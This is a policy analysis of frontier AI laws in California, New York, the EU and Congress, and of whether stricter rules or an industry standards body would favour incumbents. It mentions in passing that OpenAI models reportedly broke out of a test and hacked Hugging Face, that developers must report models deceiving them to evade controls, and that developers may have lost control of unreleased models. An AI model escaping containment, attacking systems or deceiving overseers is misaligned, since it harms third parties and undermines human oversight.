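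3. they report regularly and take part in reviews that compare their results with those of others who tried different methods;
4. the participants revise the goals, measures and procedures in response.

Sabel and Zeitlin expect correcting rules as evidence comes in to work when nobody knows the best solution in advance and no single participant can impose one. Participants may also need a reason to cooperate, such as the prospect of a much worse rule if they refuse.

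California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and report to the state, but it gives no agency the job of comparing the frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of who must comply, and the Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework. METR and the Future of Life Institute do compare frameworks, but they see only the published text and can't change the law.

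Results are also harder to compare in AI than in food safety, where an inspector can test the fish. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of ten years passing without one would be about 60 percent. If each developer's yearly risk were 0.1 percent, it would be about 95 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which risk figure was right.

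Regulators have to learn from near misses instead, and SB 53 requires developers to report few of them. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Deception in tests designed to provoke it is excluded. Legislators narrowed some of these categories in September 2025 to events that cause harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

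### Who can change what

The table shows who has the power to revise each part of the three regimes.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for coverage | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from 2028 | European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| Models below the computing threshold | Legislature | Legislature | Commission can designate them one by one |
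| Which risks count | Legislature, with no scheduled review | Legislature, and the yearly report can recommend changes | Revision of the Code, within the limits of the AI Act |
| What developers must report | Legislature | Oversight office can add requirements | Revision of the Code, within the limits of the AI Act |

### California

The Department of Technology must send recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. They cover only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, they are meant to keep the first two definitions at the frontier of AI development and limit the third to "well-resourced" companies. If the department does this well, it should recommend raising the computing threshold as training runs grow, which would help new entrants.

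The three definitions do not include catastrophic risk. The department also has no instruction to review the ten topics a framework must cover, the reporting deadlines or the penalties.

The department has to consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered. It also has to align with any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes. If Congress copied California's thresholds into a federal law, this requirement would push the department towards keeping the state's original figures.

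Orrick describes the law as "designed to evolve" and expects the thresholds to keep pace with technology. That is optimistic, because the legislature can ignore the recommendations. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues more cautiously that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of the frontier.

The bill originally let the Attorney General redefine covered developers by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations to satisfy the bill's opponents. The defenders' reply therefore relies on a mechanism that those opponents had already weakened. The change did give small developers some security, since the Attorney General could have extended the law to them without a vote.

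The California Department of Technology invited comments from anyone through an online form and agreed to review those it received before June 1, 2026, according to its *transparency in frontier ai act*. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists due dates as far ahead as 2039. In August 2026, the entry showed no report filed.

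The comment period closed a month before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, so the people who answered the department's form could not have considered the attack. The department still can, because the statute requires it to assess recent evidence.

California's largest steps towards revision in 2026 came from outside this process. On September 18, after alarm over several such incidents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), the order asked experts to consider independent audits and a built-in way to shut models off, but did not require developers to build one.

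The results came two months later, in a report that the state's Government Operations Agency prepared with advice from four experts. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends giving the state power to order a shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents these as recommendations, so none binds a developer yet.

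Newsom has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Legislators had dropped outside audits from SB 53, but fourteen months later the state was recommending mandatory outside testing and had begun to organise the people who could do it.

This is good evidence that California's law can be changed. It is weaker evidence that regulators learn through the statute itself, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident that did most to change the politics. If the company had not disclosed the incident, the state's reporting system might never have recorded it.

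### New York

New York's oversight office will be able to write general rules and consider new reporting requirements. SB 53 gives no Californian agency these powers, and the only regulations it authorises would let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lists examples of requirements the office may consider, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident and the delivery of safety frameworks to the office. If the office collected every framework and assigned staff to compare them, New York would come closer than California to what Sabel and Zeitlin describe.

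From January 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. These can concern any part of the law, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The report goes to the governor, the leaders of both parties in the legislature and the senior members of two committees, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Gluck expects New York to adapt its law mainly through regulators and California mainly through legislators.

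The rulemaking power begins on January 1, 2027, so there is no record to judge yet. On September 21, 2026, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the office, known as DIGIT. He is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10. A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act and develop policy proposals (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

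State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0 in late October, without waiting for the office's advice. It would require evaluations of developers' safety practices by state-licensed examiners and quarterly reports on how far companies have automated their AI research. The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

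The bill would also change which companies have to comply. Its duties would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, according to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*. This would restore the kind of test that the March 2026 amendment removed, and would cover well-funded entrants that have not yet released a product, which the revenue threshold exempts. For example, a laboratory that had raised $2 billion and earned almost nothing would be covered once it had spent more than half of that on frontier models within three years.

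The sponsors are therefore trying to correct the act before it takes effect. That counts against the fear that legislators will lose interest once a law has passed. But the correction would narrow an exemption that defenders of the act cite as protection for entrants, so a company planning to rely on the exemption can't be sure it will last.

### The European Union

The European Commission has more freedom than either state to decide which models the rules cover. Under the AI Act, it can change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. It can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include the model's benchmark results, its number of users and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have access to it.

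A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI providers, can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model meets these criteria or poses a concrete risk in the EU. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a new assessment after six months. Under the Act, the AI Office must support revisions of the Code of Practice, so the list of risks and the tests can change without a new law.

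On paper, the EU's regime is the most flexible of the three, but smaller developers have gained little from that flexibility so far. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act extended some support measures to small mid-caps. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested raising the compute threshold more than a year ago, but it is still 10^25 FLOP.

The Code also makes it easier to raise demands than to relax them. Its state-of-the-art standard rises without a Commission decision, but the Commission must act to raise the computing threshold, a change that would relieve entrants.

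### Why rules harden

A law stays as written unless a majority votes to change it, and that takes a good part of a year. Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect the following January. If legislators acted at the same pace on a recommendation made on January 1, 2027, the new threshold would apply from January 2028. On Epoch AI's median projection, the largest training run could by then be more than four times as large. By contrast, Anthropic revised its own policy four times between February and July 2026.

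Small firms in other industries did get relief eventually, but a new AI developer could run out of money in much less time than that took. Congress permanently exempted small listed companies from the outside audit required by Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act eight years after passing the Act, although regulators had postponed the requirement in the meantime. The European Commission proposed a more generous exemption from the GDPR's record-keeping rule seven years after the regulation took effect.

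Legislators could write laws that adjust themselves. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run, for example, would rise as the largest runs grew. But a developer would then need to know how large its competitors' training runs were to tell whether the law covered it, and under SB 53 the department should prefer definitions that a company can apply before it begins training. Legislators could also set an expiry date, which SB 53 lacks, so that those who want to keep a threshold would have to act to renew it. But companies that dislike the whole law could then try to end it by blocking the renewal.

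Incumbents that spend money complying with a rule gain an interest in keeping it as it is. OpenAI and Anthropic have written documents around California's list of topics, which New York has copied. A state that replaced these topics with a different approach would make some of that work obsolete. Viscusi made a similar argument about the cotton dust limits, and that argument has the weaknesses Carpenter and Moss identified.

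The companies' behaviour in 2026 only partly fits this account. In August OpenAI asked California to add duties that matched safeguards the company had already begun to pay for, a change that would leave the form of the law intact. But Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said it is probably time to reconsider the thresholds. Neither company has publicly argued that SB 53 needs no further changes.

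The federal government could end the states' experiment. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the Californian and New York laws could be prime targets. The order has not so far stopped officials in either state from proposing to go further. But if a court struck down the laws or Congress overrode them, the states would lose their reporting systems before the first few years of evidence had come in.

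### Who supplies the evidence

What the states learn about safety practices will come mostly from the largest developers, because smaller ones have few reporting duties or none.

Exemptions lower entrants' costs, but they also leave entrants' methods out of the record officials will use to write the next version of the rules. If a start-up found a cheaper way to prevent misuse, officials comparing frameworks would not learn of it unless the company volunteered it. They would see five or ten large companies doing similar things and could easily conclude that there was no other responsible way to work.

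Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode told Fox-Sowell that much of what regulators and the public know comes from companies' voluntary disclosures or from employees who speak up and sometimes lose their careers for it. He said outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had limited access to company information and only a few days to review it. Snyder was arguing for the RAISE Act 2.0, which would send in licensed examiners, but he is right that outsiders lack information, since the statutes rely on each company's account of its own assessments.

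Confidentiality makes that account harder to check. California exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of risk from internal use from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share the incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature or other agencies, but the statute does not authorize it to share the summaries, which only staff with a specific need may read. It is unclear whether the Department of Technology could see the summaries when it writes its recommendations.

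From January 2027, the public will get a yearly report on incidents in anonymous, aggregated form. Because so few companies are covered, officials may have to remove a lot of detail to keep readers from identifying them. These limits protect trade secrets and keep dangerous information from attackers, but they also make it hard for an entrant, or anyone else outside the government, to dispute the lessons officials draw.

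*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would let more officials compare the same evidence, although most of it would still come from the same companies. New York has also announced a research centre to examine whether AI systems are safe and secure (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). If the centre tests models from small and open-source developers too, it could supply some of the evidence that the statutory reports leave out.

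Entrants and open-source developers can give input in California. The statute requires the department to consider the open-source community, among others, and any individual could fill in the department's form. Anyone can also report a critical safety incident, but the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from frontier developers and can choose whether to review those from the public. If Hugging Face, the open-source platform attacked in the year's best-known incident, had reported the attack to the state, the office would not have had to review the report.

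California did not identify any of the four advisers on its November recommendations as working for a leading AI developer. Three are academics, and the fourth, Jason Goldman, was an early product leader at Google and Twitter. This makes it harder to argue that incumbents wrote the proposals. But the state did not describe any of the advisers as representing start-ups or open-source developers either, and the recommended baseline standards would apply to all AI companies.

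The official reviews in California and New York don't have to cover whether the laws protect incumbents. California's department must consider technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. New York's office must report on incidents, model safety and other matters relevant to the act's purposes. Neither has to find out what compliance costs or whether any developer delayed a model, stayed small or gave up because of the law. Evidence of danger tends to emerge without a review, through incidents that make the news, but there is little evidence of companies that never enter the market.

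The Department of Technology could start to fill this gap by asking developers above and below each threshold what they spend on compliance. It would need a different form, because in its 2026 form it told respondents to leave out confidential and proprietary information, and most companies would treat their compliance costs as confidential.

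## Would stricter rules or an industry standards body favour incumbents more?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let a developer release any model, provided it publishes the required documents. After a series of AI incidents in the summer of 2026, legislators, safety groups and the companies themselves proposed stricter measures, such as regular outside evaluation, government approval before release, or a standards body run by the leading companies. Unlike the existing paperwork, these measures would give someone other than the developer a say in when a model is released, which could deter entrants.

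The proposals can be compared by what an entrant would have to do before releasing a model. The laboratory described earlier has raised $2 billion, earns $20 million a year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In California it would publish a short transparency report and could start selling the model the same day.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on September 29, with penalty amounts and some time limits still bracketed or blank. The bill would make the Department of Commerce the regulator of frontier AI. Outside evaluators would grade models every 180 days, and a single federal court in Washington could suspend a dangerous model for an initial 45 days.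 States could no longer impose their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting or evaluation, but they would keep their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection.

The draft sets a computing threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's, and a revenue threshold of $500 million. According to Rijo, it would require the biggest laboratories to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside experts to check their models.

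The lower computing threshold would probably cover large companies that SB 53 leaves out, such as Aramco, whose Metabrain model falls between the two thresholds. A rich company from another industry would then have to follow the rules even if it entered the market with a mid-sized model.

David Sacks attacked the threshold the day after the leak. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is right that many more companies would cross the threshold, because a training run of that size cost around $10 million in 2025, which many start-ups could raise. But the revenue test appears to reserve most of the heavy duties for companies with large sales, so his warning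 would be stronger against a bill without such a test.

For a company just over the revenue threshold, evaluation would be the main new cost. By The Future Society's estimate, two outside evaluations a year would cost about €820,000, or just under 0.2 percent of the company's revenue. That is about the same as the highest estimate for its paperwork. A company with several models would pay more, unless an evaluator could check them together.

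### Too weak for safety advocates

Safety advocates thought the draft demanded too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves without needing a licence or meeting any official standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that a laboratory could also pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

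The advocates also thought the draft made it too hard to stop a dangerous model. Commerce would have to petition the court and make its own case, independent of any evaluator's findings. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Since the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, Calvin thought it would probably make such orders harder to obtain than they are now.

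Hashim's remaining complaint was that the draft was too rigid. Under it, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the states could not fill the gap, so any stronger rule would need an act of Congress. He did praise its provisions on company security and credit it with ways of handling escaped models and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered for the company in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He said the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wants. He promised to revise the wording on state law so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful test to suspensions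 because a government could abuse the power to halt a model, but he agreed that the test must not be so strict that nobody ever uses the power.

Mowshowitz replied that officials should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent. He added that an evaluator chosen by the lab would probably be the government's only source of information inside it.

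The draft is less demanding than what Anthropic proposed in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares that framework to aviation regulation, because it would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Under a proposal OpenAI published eight days earlier, the evaluator could not block anything.

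If Anthropic had wanted a barrier against entrants, it would have had reason to keep licensed evaluators and a government veto in the draft, since it could cope with both more easily than a newcomer. Hashim's explanation is that Anthropic dropped them to protect itself, because the executive branch had targeted it. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. An entrant would gain from the same protection, since a mistaken suspension would stop all its sales if it had only one model.

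### What outside evaluation would change

Bullock expects a race to the bottom wherever developers pay their auditors and the auditors need no licence. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law that requires audits but doesn't explicitly empower the state to write detailed rules for them. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have let an agency license auditors, revoke their licences, police conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for their work.

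An unlicensed audit would be cheap for an entrant but would do little to protect the public. Licensing evaluators makes their audits more credible but could make evaluators scarce. If few firms qualified and the leading developers kept them busy all year, an entrant might have to wait or pay a premium. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring licensed evaluators to accept small clients, or by having a public laboratory do some of the tests.

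Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, hopes for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. More verifiers would help entrants, provided the verifiers competed on price and skill rather than leniency.

Official standards for safety documents would also raise entrants' costs. California's SB 53 allows modest frameworks, and Bullock reports that xAI complies by publishing a "barebones" one that describes its practices only in general terms. The Great American AI Act would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks, which could have ruled out this cheap way to comply.

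Outside audits may start before Congress passes any AI legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much they require before a release. The table applies each one to the laboratory with $20 million in revenue.

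| Proposal | What the laboratory must do before release | Who could block the model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for comparison | Publish a short transparency report | Nobody, under the act |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Publish a report on the model | Commerce, in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably only light duties, because of its low revenue | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
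| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval, if the bill covers it | The new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Pass government tests against government standards, even before using the model in-house, if the bill covers it | Commerce |

The FRONTIER Act places more requirements on developers with higher revenue and AI spending. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23 with three tiers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that every developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, whatever its size, must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must add continuing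 assessment by a licensed evaluator. The Canary Institute expects about five companies to fall in this top tier.

These tiers favour entrants by applying the most expensive duty only to the leaders, which raises the leaders' costs rather than their rivals'. But the middle tier burdens entrants at a lower revenue than California's law does. If a company has to pass both the revenue and spending thresholds, the laboratory would start in the lowest tier, then need a framework and a yearly audit once its revenue reached $50 million and its spending $1 billion. California would not require a framework until its revenue reached $500 million.

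The July bill would also let Commerce suspend any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could suspend it provisionally for 45 days and then for 90. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that the developer could demand a fast hearing at which Commerce would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost the developer $10 million per violation per day, or half its annual revenue. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

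The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would create a full licensing system in which independent organisations evaluate advanced models and developers need approval before releasing them. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require independent monitors at all AI companies.

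The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Because government staff would do the testing, an entrant might pay less for evaluation than it would with private auditors. But it could not release its model, or even use it in-house, until the tests were over.

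The delay caused by an approval requirement could hurt an entrant most. Suppose the laboratory spends $600 million a year on staff and computing. A three-month review would cost it $150 million while it had no new product to sell. That is more than 100 times the highest estimate for a large developer's paperwork under the state laws. An incumbent would also have to wait, and its delayed sales might be worth more in dollars, but it could keep selling its previous model. Investors would also have to consider the chance of refusal. A 10 percent chance of losing a $100 million training run adds $10 million to its expected cost.

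Ryan's study of cement plants is a closer precedent for AI licensing than for SB 53, because the plants also needed permits. An AI licence would still be less restrictive than the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of airlines, since the regulator would consider only whether a model was safe enough. The board could reject a safe airline because it saw no need for another one.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The delay would give entrants time to prepare, but it could help incumbents more, because they could release several models before approval was required. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Liability grows with the harm done, so it burdens a small developer less than a fixed cost does, unless insurers charge newcomers more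 because they know little about them.

A formal licence might also be better for entrants than the informal system it would replace. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under an informal system, a company's fate can depend on its access to officials, and the leading companies have far more access than start-ups. Published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would give a newcomer a fairer chance. So far, though, the best-known target of the informal system is Anthropic, an incumbent.

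### Slowing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed going beyond tests of individual models. Frontier laboratories would undergo mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories, and the government could block risky training. He also suggested that a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

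The waiting period alone would do little to keep out the example laboratory. It applies to using a model in research, not to selling it, and an entrant that is catching up rarely has a model much stronger than anyone else's. If the leaders had to pause and their followers did not, the gap would shrink. The testing and the power to block training would be a greater burden if they also applied to entrants.

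A limit on how fast models may improve threatens competition more than a limit on how capable they may be. Suppose a leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and an entrant scores 80. If a regulator caps everyone at 110, the entrant can catch up. If it instead lets everyone gain at most 10 points a year, a leader that uses its full allowance will always be at least 20 points ahead.

The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues welcome this power because it could stop fully automated AI research. To avoid protecting the leaders, the regulator would have to apply the limits only at the frontier and let companies behind it advance faster.

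### A standards authority run by the leading companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They now plan to go ahead without it.

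The reported plan names no other members and does not settle who could join, how members would vote or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The three founders would therefore initially control the tests. At first the authority could not stop the example laboratory from releasing anything, but it would become a barrier if large customers, insurers or a later law required its certificate.

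The companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Most firms that trade securities for the public must join. But the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Federal law also requires FINRA to represent its members fairly and forbids rules that burden competition without good reason. The planned AI authority would copy FINRA's role as a private regulator without any of these legal checks.

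FINRA reserves seats on its board for small firms. Firms with up to 150 registered staff elect three board members, mid-sized firms elect one, and firms with 500 or more elect three. Board members from outside the industry outnumber those from within it. This arrangement dates from 2007, when FINRA's predecessor merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Small firms lost influence in the change, because every firm previously had an equal vote and most firms were small. One small firm, Standard Investment Chartered, sued over the merger, but the courts held that the regulator was immune from the suit.

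The number of brokerage firms has fallen since then, from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. Small-firm seats did not prevent the decline. But the decline is weak evidence that FINRA reduced the number of firms, because the financial crisis, mergers and falling commissions also reduced it, and some brokers became investment advisers, whom FINRA does not regulate. About nine in ten of the remaining firms are still small.

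Reserved seats would help less in AI than in brokerage, which has thousands of small firms that can organise and vote. The AI developers most in need of protection may not exist yet. Seats for open-source developers, business customers and members of the public would partly substitute, since they all stand to gain from new competitors.

People who worry about monopoly can point to a case in which an industry used a standards body to keep out a rival. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was considering whether to approve plastic conduit, a pipe that protects electrical wiring, in a model code that many governments adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the plastic product lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to their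 actions. The steel companies had to recruit voters because they did not control the association, whereas the founders of an AI authority would already control it.

A coalition of advocacy groups also opposes letting companies set the rules, mainly on safety grounds. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Public Citizen and Consumer Reports asked Congress to give the government power to set binding standards. They argued that the companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Government standards would also answer part of the monopoly objection, though an agency may still rely on the leading companies for advice.

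Defenders of an industry body can reply that it would have the technical staff that agencies struggle to hire, and that it could start work before Congress agrees on a bill. A certificate could even help an entrant, since a bank that has never heard of a new laboratory might buy its model if a trusted body had tested it. That would work only if any developer could take the tests at a reasonable price and someone other than its competitors marked them.

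### The antitrust dispute

Competitors that agree on how fast to develop a product may break antitrust law, even if their purpose is safety. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

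An agreement among the leading developers to slow down could harm customers by delaying better models. It would not necessarily harm entrants, because competitors outside the agreement could use the time to catch up. The leaders would then have a commercial reason to ask for a law that bound everyone. They would also have a safety reason, since a slowdown that some developers ignored might not make AI safer. A waiver that covered only the exchange of safety information would create much less risk than one that let companies agree on release dates.

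### Which measures would deter entry most

The ranking below runs from the strongest deterrent to the weakest. It assumes that each measure applies to the example laboratory.

1. **Approval before release.** It combines a delay with a chance of refusal, and both fall hardest on a company with one product. A firm deadline, after which the developer could go ahead unless the regulator objected, would remove much of the delay.
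2. **Compulsory certification by a body that incumbents control.** This could be worse than a government licence if the founders used the tests against a competitor. It ranks second because the planned authority is voluntary and antitrust law would limit such abuse.
3. **Limits on the rate of improvement.** A uniform limit would stop an entrant from catching up after it had reached the market, but it would not stop the entrant from selling a weaker or cheaper model.
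4. **Regular outside evaluation.** The fee is small beside the cost of training. The deterrent would become much stronger if licensed evaluators were scarce and a developer had to finish an evaluation before each release.
5. **Emergency suspension.** Few entrants would ever face an order, and those that did would probably have a dangerous model. Investors would worry more if officials could act without giving reasons.
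6. **Disclosure.** The laboratory would spend at most tens of thousands of dollars on paperwork and would not have to wait for anyone's permission.

Exemptions could change this order. A licence required only of the five largest developers would deter fewer entrants than a yearly audit of every start-up that trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The leaders would bear most of the cost of licensing, but a smaller developer could release an equally dangerous model without approval.
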